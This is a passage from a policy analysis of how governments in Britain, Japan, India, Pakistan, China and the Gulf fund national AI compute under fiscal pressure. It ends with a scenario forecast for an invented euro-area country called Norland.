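A tracker could easily count some British funding twice. In June 2026 the government published an AI Hardware Plan with £750 million for a national AI supercomputer. Astro Awani's *UK peruntuk AS$1 bilion bangunkan superkomputer nasional dengan AI* (2026), a Malaysian report, describes this as a new allocation, but the sum matches the amount for Edinburgh a year earlier and may be the same money.

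### Japan moves AI into the regular budget

Japan began its current AI and chip policy with money from supplementary budgets, which also paid for many of its laboratories in the 1990s. Parliament approved about 3.9 trillion yen of support for chips between fiscal 2021 and 2023, nearly all of it in such budgets. In November 2024 Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba promised more than 10 trillion yen in public support for AI and chips by fiscal 2030.

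Most of this funding supports chip production, including Rapidus, a state-backed company building a factory for advanced chips in Hokkaido. Much less goes to compute. In April 2024, for example, the economy ministry, METI, offered five companies up to 72.5 billion yen towards AI computers whose capacity they would rent out.

In fiscal 2026 METI's regular budget for AI and chips nearly quadrupled. The rise looks very different once the supplementary budgets are included.

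| Budget | AI and chip support, trillion yen |
|---|---|
| Supplementary, fiscal 2024 | about 1.5 |
| Regular, fiscal 2025 | about 0.33 |
| Supplementary, fiscal 2025 | about 0.25 |
| Regular, fiscal 2026 | about 1.24 |

Japan usually passes a supplementary budget in the winter, a few months before the next regular budget takes effect, so it makes sense to count each with the regular budget that follows. The first pair provided about 1.8 trillion yen in support and the second about 1.5 trillion. Support fell by nearly a fifth, while the share from the regular budget rose from 18 to 83 percent.

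A smaller sum in the regular budget may be worth more to a company planning a factory or a data centre than a larger supplementary one. The finance ministry caps ministries' requests based on the previous year's regular budget, so officials have a baseline to defend for any programme already in it. Supplementary money has no such baseline, and officials have to justify it again every year. Japan's science funding followed this pattern after 1990, growing steadily in the regular budget while supplements were erratic.

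Japan now relies less on stimulus packages to fund AI and more on its regular budget, where AI competes directly with pensions and defence. AI funding will probably grow more slowly there than it could in an emergency package. Japan's public finances have also become more sensitive to interest rates, and borrowing is becoming more expensive, unlike in the 1990s. The ten-year interest rate passed 2 percent in December 2025, and debt service takes about 31 trillion of the 122 trillion yen in the fiscal 2026 budget.

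### India and Pakistan

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years, of which 45.6 billion was for computing. The yearly budgets have been far smaller than this total suggests.

| Fiscal year, from April | Original budget, billion rupees | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| 2025–26 | 20.0 | 8.0 |
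| 2026–27 | 10.0 | due in early 2027 |

The revised estimate is the finance ministry's late-year forecast of what a programme will spend. On these figures, the mission spent about 9 percent of its five-year total in its first two years. If it spends all of this year's budget, it will have spent 19 percent after three years.

India's AI mission spent far less than its allocation, probably more because of how it pays for computing than because of austerity. It mostly leaves companies to own the GPUs and covers up to 40 percent of what approved users pay to rent them, so it spends little until people use them. India was reducing its deficit gradually, but its economy was growing by more than 6 percent a year, and the finance ministry cut the mission's 2026–27 budget only after the mission had underspent.

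By late 2025, companies had made about 38,000 GPUs available at an average price of about 65 rupees per GPU-hour after the subsidy. If the state pays the full 40 percent, its share is about 43 rupees. Keeping every GPU busy all year would then cost the state more than 14 billion rupees, well above the mission's budget for 2026–27. The state is therefore not paying for anything close to full use of the GPUs on offer. In a downturn, the government could reduce its support by approving fewer users.

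India also supports data centres through the tax system. Its 2026 budget gave foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on some of the business they run from Indian data centres. The cost won't appear in the IndiaAI budget and will be hard to measure. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) warns that the public can bear much of the risk while companies keep much of the return if governments use such arrangements too freely. Countries may also undercut one another with more generous terms.

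Pakistan has much less room to spend. Interest took 8.2 trillion of the 17.6 trillion rupees in its federal budget for 2025–26, and the country depends on a loan programme from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). In February 2026 the prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, nevertheless promised $1 billion of investment in AI by 2030. It is unclear how much of this has been budgeted or spent.

Pakistan can offer surplus electricity more easily than money. In May 2025 its finance ministry set aside 2,000 megawatts for bitcoin mining and AI data centres. The country has more power stations than it can use and pays many of them even when they are idle, so selling the extra power cheaply could make sense. But that July, officials told a Senate committee that the IMF had not agreed to a proposed discount for bitcoin miners and other heavy users. A government short of money may turn to hidden subsidies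 such as cheap electricity, and its lenders may block those too.

### Should public money pay for compute?

Writing for the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that governments should not spend scarce public funds on a lucrative industry. They estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre full of recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month. Companies therefore have every reason to build wherever they can get power soon, and only a very large subsidy would change their choice of country.

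In one model, a six-month delay reduces the value of an American data centre by $353 million, and a one-year delay reduces it by $543 million. Data centres take about ten months longer to bring into operation in Britain than in the United States. If British projects lose value at a similar rate, closing that gap would be worth roughly $480 million to each project's owner. The British government could close much of it by speeding up permits and reforming the queue for grid connections, which would cost far less than an equivalent subsidy.

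The case against subsidies is stronger in poorer countries. *Two speed AI*, an opinion piece in India's DT Next, says wages and debt service take up to 80 percent of public spending in many developing economies. In November 2026, the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argued that governments in these countries have little room for costly AI industrial policies and often measure the full budget effect of such policies poorly. It argued that they would do better to help businesses adopt AI.

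Selling computing to foreigners is unlikely to pay for the buildout either. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) modelled this trade for 85 countries and found that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent, because countries pay similar prices for hardware. Modest doubts about a country's regulation or reliability can cancel the advantage of cheap electricity.

The credit rating agency Moody's warned that debt-funded AI projects create "indirect but potentially material" fiscal exposure, according to Fortune (2026). If AI also reduces employment, governments could lose payroll tax revenue just as they need to spend more on social support.

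Advocates of domestic capacity reply that these calculations leave out security. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Chatham House), describes growing concern that relying on other countries for AI makes a state vulnerable. Some governments will accept higher costs or less mature technology to avoid that reliance. Adshead (2026), in *Data dive*, links a wave of European and British measures to evidence that the United States can use an AI "kill switch". A country that can lose access to foreign AI may reasonably want some computing of its own, even if renting is cheaper, just as it may keep a strategic oil reserve.

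Much of what Europe plans to buy would offer only partial protection. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the gigafactories' chips will still be American. A foreign government could not easily switch off a machine that Europeans run themselves, but it could block the replacement chips the site would need within about six years. Open Future notes that the tender lets large foreign cloud companies act as anchor customers, and that the services they run there may fall outside the sovereignty conditions. Joshi (2026), who examines India and the United Arab Emirates in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes that complete independence is unrealistic for most countries, but that they don't have to depend on the United States or China.

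Much of the disagreement comes from treating all compute alike. Carnegie's argument applies well to the commercial part of a gigafactory, whose customers can pay market prices, but poorly to defence computing and to Edinburgh, where a scientist modelling heart disease could not afford those prices. A government that had to choose in a downturn would have a better case for protecting research machines and a modest secure reserve than for subsidising commercial data centres. It might do the opposite, because commercial projects have richer sponsors. Bego expects that strategic rivalry could also pressure governments to prop up the AI market if investors lose confidence.

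### Where the programmes stand

| Country or group | Pressure | Decision | Delay | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy: Leonardo and ICSC | 2020 recession, high debt | Used EU recovery money for the national centre and an upgrade | No clear delay from fiscal pressure | Operating; recovery funding has ended |
| EU: gigafactories | Little uncommitted money before 2028 | Promised to buy computing time instead of paying for construction | Call opened seven months late, partly for legal reasons | Call open since July; €1 billion of EU money committed |
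| Britain: Edinburgh | £22 billion shortfall in 2024 | Shelved in August 2024, revived in June 2025 | More than two years | Building under construction; computer not yet contracted |
| Britain: first £300 million for AI research computing | The same shortfall | Continued | None apparent | Operating |
| Japan: AI and chips | High debt, rising interest rates | Moved most support to the regular budget | None apparent | Appropriated for fiscal 2026; projects at various stages |
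| India: IndiaAI Mission | Gradual deficit reduction, slow spending | Halved the yearly budget for 2026–27 | Far behind its five-year spending plan | Operating through private providers |
| Pakistan | Heavy interest costs, IMF programme | Promised $1 billion for AI and 2,000 megawatts for bitcoin mining and data centres | Power discount lacked IMF agreement in 2025 | Announced |

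## State-directed compute in China and the Gulf

China's cities own finance companies that borrow on their behalf, and the Gulf monarchies own sovereign funds and oil companies, so both can pay for computing without waiting for an annual budget. Both are also under financial strain, China from a property slump that began in 2021 and the Gulf from the war between the United States and Iran, which closed the Strait of Hormuz. Both downturns coincide with a worldwide AI boom, so low chip prices cannot explain what these states buy.

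### China's lost land income

China's economy is still growing, but its local governments have suffered a revenue shock. They sell developers the right to use urban land and have long relied on the proceeds to build infrastructure and service debt. Land income peaked at 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 and had roughly halved by 2025. In the first ten months of 2026 it fell another 25.8 percent, to 1.85 trillion yuan, according to Chen Yikan's *Nearing 20 Trillion Yuan* (2026).

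Other income did not make up for the lost land revenue. Xinhua's *China's fiscal revenue maintains steady growth on higher tax receipts* (2026) reports that local governments' ordinary revenue, mostly taxes, grew by 2.9 percent. That is about 300 billion yuan, less than half of the 640 billion they lost on land. The loss of freely usable money was smaller than 640 billion, because much land income is spent on compensating residents and preparing sites. The central government's revenue grew faster, by 7.5 percent.

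China keeps land income and some bond money in a separate "government fund" budget. Spending from this fund fell by 13.8 percent while ordinary spending rose by 1 percent, so the two together shrank by about 3 percent. Science and technology spending in the ordinary budget grew by 0.5 percent. Its share of that budget fell slightly, but its share of the two budgets combined rose by about 3.5 percent. Quoting only the combined share could make an almost flat science budget look like a shift towards technology.

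### How cities paid for computing centres

Most local government spending on computing is not classified as science spending. In March 2020, early in the pandemic, China's leaders called for faster construction of "new infrastructure", which included data centres. In 2022 they launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a plan to build data centres in western regions with cheap power and connect them to users in the east.

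Many cities then built AI computing centres, which mainly contain AI chips. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China had 60 in 2023. *China's 500 AI Computing Centres* (Saige Dadao, 2026) reports more than 500 by June 2026, with nearly 400 others planned or under construction. The two counts may use different definitions, but that can't explain such a large increase.

Many of these cities hoped that computing would replace property as a source of growth. Sheng, Wang and Long (2026), in *Local Governments Planning for AI Should Not Favour Investment over Consumption*, consider this hope an illusion. A centre with a thousand chips needs only a few dozen staff, and unlike a new housing estate, it creates no demand for furniture or appliances. They estimate that local governments and their finance companies make up about 35 percent of investors in such centres.

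Cities can pay for the centres partly with special bonds, which must be repaid from the project's income and do not count towards the official deficit. In December 2024 the central government allowed local governments to use special bonds as equity in computing projects. It also raised the share of a province's project bonds that could serve as equity from 25 to 30 percent.

Whether a city can repay its loan depends on how much of the centre's capacity is rented out. Suppose the city's finance company borrows 1 billion yuan for a centre that costs 50 million a year to run and could earn 400 million a year if fully rented. Ignoring interest, a fully rented centre repays the loan in about three years. At 30 percent use, it earns 120 million a year and keeps 70 million after running costs. If the chips become obsolete after five years, the centre has repaid only 350 million, and the city still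 owes 650 million, with less land income to cover it.

Officials have often been too optimistic about such projects. A national audit of nine provinces in 2024 found problems with the use of 132.6 billion yuan of special bonds, according to Caixin's *Repayment Question Looms as China Speeds Up Special Bond Issuance* (2026). Earlier audits found that localities exaggerated future income to get projects approved. These audits covered projects of all kinds, so they do not show how common the practice is in computing.

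The property slump also leaves less bond money for new projects. By mid-November, local governments had sold about 4.1 trillion yuan of new special bonds in 2026, but almost 1.2 trillion went to refinancing old debts and paying overdue bills, according to Chen Yikan's *New Special Bonds Pass 4 Trillion Yuan Again* (2026). That left about 2.9 trillion for projects, compared with nearly 4 trillion in 2022. Almost 90 percent of the project money went to areas such as transport, industrial parks, housing and water. The remaining 300 billion yuan or so covered everything else, including computing, although some computing centres may be counted as part of an industrial park.

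Some cities support technology by investing in companies instead. *Chinese Local Gov'ts Sell USD7.4 Billion of Special Bonds* (Chen Yikan, 2025) reported that nine localities had announced plans since June 2025 for 52 billion yuan of special bonds to top up technology investment funds. Stanford APARC's *How China's Debt-Ridden Local Governments Are Rewriting Their Economic Development Playbook* describes how officials in Shandong and Jiangsu transfer profitable state firms to struggling finance companies, which then look healthier, can borrow again, and invest in start-ups. These provinces have therefore kept funding technology despite a revenue shock, but the shock has made that funding depend on more complicated borrowing.

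### How much capacity is idle

Estimates of how much Chinese computing capacity is in use vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. Guancha's *China's Compute Glut Is a False Problem* (2026) distinguishes five measures, including whether racks contain equipment, how heavily the chips are used, and whether anyone pays for the results. The highest figure below comes from an editorial in the financial newspaper Yicai (2026), and the lowest comes from industry sources in a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2025).

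| What the figure measures | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Racks that contain equipment, all data centres, June 2026 | 71.4% | Yicai |
| Available chip-hours that customers used, 2025 | 36.8% | Saige Dadao |
| Average use of AI computing centres | about 30% | Sheng and colleagues |
| Use of data centres in the local building boom, 2025 | 20–30% | Malay Mail |

The chip-hour figure comes from a government think tank, which counted 3.8 billion available hours and 1.4 billion used. About 430,000 chips could provide 3.8 billion hours in a year, but Saige Dadao puts annual demand for Chinese-made AI chips at more than 4.2 million. The count therefore probably leaves out most of the chips that large internet companies run for themselves.

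Those companies report the opposite problem. Alibaba's chief executive told investors that hardly any chips in its cloud servers were idle. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with over 24 gigawatts of capacity and dismissed the idea that China's data centres are empty as a lazy assumption. Its count includes private data centres of every kind, so the ones that cities built could still be little used.

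The difference lies partly in the chips. Study Times (2026), a newspaper of the Communist Party's school for senior officials, warned in November that local state firms had bought low-end and mid-range chips that could not meet the demands of large AI models, and that moving software onto them was difficult and expensive. It also said some places had rushed to secure land and a place in the industry before they had customers. According to Saige Dadao, officials are judged on investment, the number of racks and theoretical computing power, so a centre can count as a success for them before it has users.

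Soviet output targets led to similar waste, but China has a much stronger industry and companies that compete for customers, so its waste is mostly limited to the local centres.

### Controls, then a larger plan

The central government tried to slow the boom in 2025. Malay Mail reports that the state planner began a national review, tightened checks on projects planned after 20 March, and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. It also wanted projects to have a buyer for their computing power and to meet a minimum level of use. Only three months earlier, the government had made such projects easier to finance with special bonds.

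Reuters found in government procurement documents that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Another 12.4 billion followed in the first part of 2025, most of it in Xinjiang. Project cancellations rose from 11 in 2023 to more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025, about a sixfold increase in the annual rate. Investment grew roughly tenfold from 2023 to 2024, so the rise in cancellations may reflect the greater number of projects more than any loss of enthusiasm.

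Local governments continued to announce large projects in 2026. Frank Chen's *Backlash vs boom* (2026) reports that Shatian, a small coastal town in Guangdong, plans to invest 100 billion yuan in a computing park by 2030. The county of Jiashan, near Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a centre costing 5 billion yuan. National AI computing capacity grew 177 percent in the year to June 2026, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026).

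In April 2026 China's leadership made computing one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, power, telecommunications, underground pipes and logistics. The government openly treats the programme as stimulus, intended to raise domestic demand and stabilise growth. This kind of stimulus suits China better than most countries because Chinese factories make many of the chips, so more of the money stays in the country.

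Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports that the state planner expects 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new investment in the computing network from 2026 to 2030. That is 800 billion yuan a year, more than 30 times the state investment Reuters found for 2024. But the figure is a forecast. No parliament or ministry has appropriated the money, and the planner expects companies to provide most of it. In October the finance ministry made another 250 billion yuan of special bonds available for the six networks and other major projects, according to CFi's *Finance Ministry's 550 Billion Yuan Quota Takes Effect* (2026).

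The slump probably better explains why cities accepted weak business plans than when they started building. Land income had been falling for two years before state purchases jumped in 2024. By then ChatGPT had set off a worldwide AI boom and the United States had restricted chip exports to China, and either would have encouraged building even in a healthy economy. A better test would be whether the cities that lost the most land income built the most computing. No one seems to have made that comparison, which would have to account for the national policy of building in the west, where about a third of China's AI computing capacity is located.

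### Saudi Arabia cuts its giant projects

The Gulf's troubles in 2026 are more sudden. In October the IMF expected the Saudi economy to shrink by 3.3 percent, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). In July the IMF had expected growth of 1.7 percent. Saudi output in the third quarter was 3.8 percent lower than a year earlier. Oil activity fell by 20.4 percent, while the rest of the economy grew by 1.9 percent.

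State income may have held up better than output. The IMF assumes that oil will average about $96 a barrel in 2026, 41 percent more than in 2025. At that price, a country that sold 20 percent less oil than in 2025 would still earn about 13 percent more from oil. Saudi exports may have fallen further than production, and the government also has to pay for air defence and repairs after attacks by Yemen's Houthi movement. Even so, the contraction alone does not show that the state is short of money.

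Saudi Arabia began cutting back well before the IMF forecast a contraction. By July 2025 the government was reviewing The Line, a planned linear city in the desert region of NEOM. In January 2026 it stopped work on the Mukaab, a giant building in Riyadh, and postponed the 2029 Asian Winter Games, which NEOM was to host. Ya Libnan's *Saudi Arabia shifts Vision 2030 spending amid economic and security pressure* (2026), which carries a CNBC report, reports that the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's $900 billion sovereign fund, has stopped financing the LIV Golf tour. Investment continues in manufacturing, logistics, tourism, mining and technology.

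Saudi Arabia has kept AI among its priorities while cutting back NEOM as a city. MEED's *Saudi Arabia redirects towards AI* (September 2026) described a new data-centre campus at Oxagon, NEOM's industrial port, as a sign of where the kingdom's spending was going. The campus belongs to Humain, the state's AI company.

### Who pays for Humain

PIF founded Humain in May 2025 and provided most of its early funding. PIF has since told the companies it owns to rely less on its money, according to an adviser quoted in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). Humain has looked for other funding, but most of what it has found also comes from the Saudi state.

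| Date | Step | Source of money |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | PIF founds Humain | Sovereign fund |
| October 2025 | The oil company Aramco announces a deal for a stake; Humain's chief executive aims to list the company by 2029 | State oil company; public investors later |
| January 2026 | The National Infrastructure Fund outlines up to $1.2 billion for 250 megawatts of data centres | State fund |
| September 2026 | Humain prepares its listing and seeks $2.5 billion for a data-centre fund | Saudi and foreign investors, if they agree |
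| 1 November 2026 | Aramco completes its purchase of 49 percent, with about $2.6 billion in cash contributions during 2026 | State oil company |
| 9 November 2026 | Humain signs $667 million of loans, the first under the January plan | State fund |

Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reports that PIF keeps the other 51 percent. The deal reduces the burden on PIF, but the Saudi state and PIF together own more than 97 percent of Aramco, so private shareholders bear only about $60 million of the $2.6 billion. Aramco is also one of the government's largest sources of income, and investing in Humain leaves it less money to pay out in dividends.

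The November loans will help pay for GPUs, substations and grid connections, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Economy minister Faisal Alibrahim chairs the fund that provides them. Later that month, he told CNBC that the kingdom no longer spends at any cost. The loans and Aramco's cash total about $3.3 billion, almost all of it public money outside the science budget.

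The listing and the planned $2.5 billion fund would bring in more private money, but the war makes both harder. Foreign direct investment in Saudi Arabia was 19.5 percent lower in the second quarter than a year earlier, and the government postponed its main investor conference to 2027 because of the attacks. Investors in a 2029 listing would also be buying shares before most of the construction money had been spent.

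### Gigawatts planned and gigawatts running

In September Humain was aiming for 1.9 gigawatts of AI computing capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. By November it had raised the 2030 target to 3 gigawatts. In early 2026 all the data centres in Saudi Arabia, including ordinary ones and those owned by other companies, had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts, about a quarter of Humain's September target for 2030 and less than a sixth of its November one.

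Reaching even the lower target would require much faster construction. Saudi Arabia added about 400 megawatts between 2021 and early 2026. Humain would have to add about 400 megawatts a year to build 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2030. The Oxagon campus is due to open in stages from the last quarter of 2027 and will eventually have 360 megawatts, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 megawatts of it.

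Money is another obstacle. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive put the full cost of a gigawatt of AI data centres at $50 billion to $60 billion, which implies $150 billion to $180 billion for 3 gigawatts. If Humain's customers supplied their own chips and servers, and those make up 70 to 80 percent of the cost, Humain would still need roughly $30 billion to $54 billion for buildings and power. The $3.3 billion it secured in November would cover 6 to 11 percent of that.

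Humain says the war has not affected its schedule. This is weak evidence, because the target is four years away and Humain could raise it without spending anything. The first phase at Oxagon will provide better evidence, since a delay there would be visible within about a year.

### Did the downturn move money towards AI?

AI's share of Saudi state investment has almost certainly risen, since the state cut other projects while Humain grew. Those cuts would have raised AI's share even if AI spending had stayed flat.

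But state spending on computing also appears to have risen. Humain did not exist before May 2025, and state bodies committed about $3.3 billion to it in 2026. Some of this cash may replace what other state companies would have spent on computing, especially as Aramco also transferred AI and digital assets to Humain, but probably not all of it does.

This shift began before the contraction. PIF founded Humain, Aramco announced its deal and the infrastructure fund outlined its loans before the IMF expected the economy to shrink. Oil averaged only about $68 a barrel in 2025, and the giant projects were already proving too expensive, so an older shortage of money may have helped AI by making rival projects look worse. In that case, fiscal pressure would still have redirected spending, but the 2026 recession would have had little to do with it. So far, the recession has mainly added to the pressure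 to find other investors. Without the recession, Saudi Arabia might have put more state money into Humain.

### Money or American chips?

Humain and the Emirati company G42 also have a reason to look for outside investors that is unrelated to public finances. Both need advanced American chips, and the United States decides who can buy them.

G42 is an Abu Dhabi AI company backed by the sovereign fund Mubadala. Hancock reports that in September its executives held early talks with American companies about selling a majority stake. The United States had recently given the Emirates a more favourable export status, which lets G42 buy advanced chips without a licence until 2027 unless its structure changes. An American majority owner could help it keep that access longer. A need for money is a less convincing motive, because Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds hold well over $1 trillion and could finance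 G42 without giving up control. The funds may still prefer to share the cost of data centres that could lose value quickly.

Saudi Arabia does not yet have the same export status, so American investors could help Humain too. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer would use 50 of the 84 planned megawatts. Selling a stake to Aramco, however, does nothing to reassure Washington, so that deal was mainly about money and perhaps about bringing the state's AI businesses together. A New York listing could both raise money and reassure Washington. Sellers who mainly wanted money would accept any investor who paid enough and would have little reason to favour Americans or offer them control.

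Qatar will be a harder test of whether a Gulf state protects AI spending when its income collapses. The IMF expects Qatar's economy to shrink by more than 10 percent in 2026, along with those of Kuwait, Bahrain and Iraq. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates can send some of their oil through pipelines that avoid the Strait of Hormuz, but Qatar's main export is liquefied natural gas, which leaves by ship through the strait. Higher energy prices do little for Qatar when it cannot ship its gas.

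In December 2025 Qatar's sovereign fund, through a new company called Qai, announced a $20 billion plan for AI infrastructure with the Canadian investor Brookfield. Large data centres take so long to build that little of it can be running yet. The fund has more than $500 billion in assets and could afford the plan even during a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz, but the government may also need that money to replace lost gas income. The IMF's forecast assumes that the strait reopens in March 2027. If it stays closed for longer, Qatar will have to choose between funding the plan and replacing gas income while it can still cancel most of the spending.

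## Forecasting national AI compute investment through a downturn

Suppose Norland, an invented euro-area country, announces in December 2026 that it will spend €500 million a year on compute from 2027 to 2029. It has average public debt, no chip industry and no large sovereign fund. A forecaster could ask how much the state will have paid for compute by 31 December 2029. That is a better question than "Will Norland invest €1.5 billion in AI?", because the government could count a speech, a vote in parliament or a signed contract as investment.

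Norland's government spends about €300 billion a year, so the compute programme would take less than 0.2 percent of its budget. The government could keep the programme through a severe round of cuts, or drop it with almost no effect on the deficit. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how ministers handle a few large orders.

### Discounting the announcements

The first step is to sort the €1.5 billion by funding stage and estimate how much of each part Norland would pay by the deadline if its economy avoided a downturn.

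| Funding stage, December 2026 | Amount, € million | Share paid by end of 2029 | Expected payment, € million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted | 300 | 95% | 285 |
| Appropriated, not contracted | 400 | 75% | 300 |
| Announced only | 800 | 40% | 320 |
| Total | 1,500 | 60% | 905 |

The shares are judgements based on a few cases. For appropriated money, American agencies committed nearly all their stimulus funds within two years, but India's AI mission spent less than half its original budget in each of its first two years. For announced money, Japan met its first Basic Plan target, but Britain has not yet ordered the Edinburgh supercomputer it promised in March 2023, and no gigafactory was under construction 16 months after the European Commission announced the programme. Given this record, 40 percent may be too high.

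### Why average slopes barely matter

In the regression results for public research spending, the slope for the leading innovators in recessions was −0.480. Adjusting these figures by that slope would add about 1.4 percentage points to spending growth for a 3 percent fall in GDP, or €7 million on a budget of €500 million.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the government cancels the year's purchases. That lowers expected spending by €100 million, about 14 times the effect of the business cycle. If the forecaster misjudges the chance of cancellation by 1.5 percentage points, the error is as large as the business cycle effect.

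The regression slopes describe gradual changes in research budgets, whereas compute spending depends on a few large orders. The regressions still show which conditions matter, above all the state of the public finances, but a forecaster has to use those conditions to estimate how likely a government is to expand, delay or cancel its compute investment.

### The risks in late 2026

Those chances depend on the type of downturn. The three types that matter most for Norland are a fall in demand while borrowing stays cheap, a revenue shock that also makes borrowing expensive, and a slump that starts in the AI industry.

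The IMF did not forecast a downturn for the euro area in October 2026. It expected the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent in 2026 and 3.4 percent in 2027. According to Xinhua, it expected only 1.1 and 1.2 percent for the euro area, because of high energy prices and weak consumer confidence. Norland's baseline forecast is therefore already close to stagnation.

The IMF also found that 32 economies accounted for 95 percent of world growth, down from 54 in April. Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, reports that AI investment was the main reason for the slightly better forecast and helped hardware suppliers such as South Korea and Malaysia most.

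The IMF's growth forecast depends on assumptions that could prove wrong. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the IMF assumed the Strait of Hormuz would reopen and the boom in AI demand would moderate. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) also assumes that governments will keep to their established policies. A forecaster therefore can't use its growth figures to predict whether a finance ministry will cut compute spending, because the figures are based on the assumption that the ministry won't change course.

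Cheap borrowing looks less likely than it did after 2008. The IMF does not expect core inflation, which excludes food and energy, to return to 2 percent in the euro area until mid-2028. That would make it harder for the European Central Bank to cut interest rates in a recession. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, report that government bond yields have risen and may be moving back towards their levels before the financial crisis.

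For the three years to the end of 2029, reasonable probabilities might be 60 percent for no serious downturn, 10 percent for a demand recession with cheap borrowing, 10 percent for a revenue shock and 20 percent for an AI slump. These probabilities are also judgements. The IMF did not assign probabilities to its scenarios.

### Expansion, delay and cancellation

Norland's government can expand, delay or cancel the spending it has not yet contracted, or keep to the plan. Contracted money is assumed to be safe. Expansion here means spending 30 percent more, close to what the American stimulus added to civilian research in 2009 and what Japan's supplementary budgets added to its regular science budget in 1998. Delay means that half the uncontracted money slips past the end of 2029.

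| Scenario | Expansion | As planned | Delay | Cancellation | Expected spending by end of 2029, € million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No downturn | – | 100% | – | – | 905 |
| Demand recession, cheap borrowing | 40% | 35% | 15% | 10% | 871 |
| Revenue shock | 5% | 25% | 40% | 30% | 604 |
| AI investment slump | 15% | 30% | 35% | 20% | 700 |

For the revenue shock, the last column adds Norland's contracted €285 million to a share of the €620 million in uncontracted spending it would pay without a downturn. Expansion contributes 6.5 percent of the €620 million (5 percent × 1.3), the original plan 25 percent, delay 20 percent (40 percent × 0.5), and cancellation nothing. These add up to 51.5 percent, or €319 million, which brings the total to €604 million.

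The probabilities for the demand recession scenario are based mainly on the years after 2008, when stimulus money paid for the Jaguar upgrade and the K computer survived its budget review. The estimated chance of cancellation is still 10 percent, because the US government later cancelled grants for next-generation machines even though it could borrow cheaply.

Expected spending falls slightly in this scenario, even though Norland has a 75 percent chance of spending at least what it planned, because expansion adds only 30 percent and cancellation removes all of the spending. If Norland already had a computer hall with spare power, as Oak Ridge did, the chances of the four outcomes might be 55, 30, 10 and 5 percent. Expected spending would then be about €945 million, more than without a recession.

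Norland might suffer a revenue shock if it suddenly lost gas income, or if a few multinationals that pay much of its corporate tax left. The closest precedent is Spain during the euro crisis, which cut research spending deeply but still installed a modest supercomputer. We consider delay more likely than cancellation because Britain, under milder pressure, shelved two projects in 2024 but soon revived the larger one.

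Saudi Arabia and China's cities kept spending on compute under severe financial pressure, but both had access to off-budget finance. If Norland had a large sovereign fund, the chances of the four outcomes might be 25, 35, 30 and 10 percent, and expected spending in a revenue shock would be about €797 million. Off-budget finance would therefore raise the programme's expected spending in that scenario by nearly €200 million.

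These probabilities all rest on a few cases, and famous machines are over-represented among them. Historians have written a good deal about the K computer, for example, but there is little record of plans that ministries quietly dropped. Cancellation is therefore probably more likely than these cases suggest.

### If AI investment slumps

The third downturn would start in AI investment, so it could change the price of compute as well as the money available to buy it. The industry's finances make such a slump plausible. Vamvakidis and Wu describe a review of 14 "circular" deals since 2023, in which AI companies invest in or lend to their own customers. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. If one of the customers fails, its suppliers lose sales and the value of their investment.

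The largest cloud companies are also borrowing more. Their share of new investment-grade bonds rose from less than 1 percent to 10 percent in two years, according to Georgieva's *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (2026). In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that in the third quarter, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their cash from operations. The companies would then have to borrow or draw on their large reserves to keep building at the same pace.

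Reports of the IMF's damage estimates differ. AFP's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026) reports that a decline in AI investment could reduce world GDP by 0.4 percent by 2028. Ifeng's *IMF Projects Three Endings for the AI Boom* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says that a bust could cut world growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points. Losing 1.3 points of growth in one year would normally lower GDP by more than 0.4 percent, so the two figures probably describe slumps of different severity. The milder slump would barely affect Norland's tax revenue, but the severe one could cause a recession in a country growing by only about 1 percent.

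Cheaper chips could encourage states to invest, and stranded data centres might be even more attractive. A bankrupt developer's half-finished site may already have a building, transformers and a grid connection, so buying it could save Norland much of the construction time. Norland would have less reason to buy the chips inside, which could be several years old.

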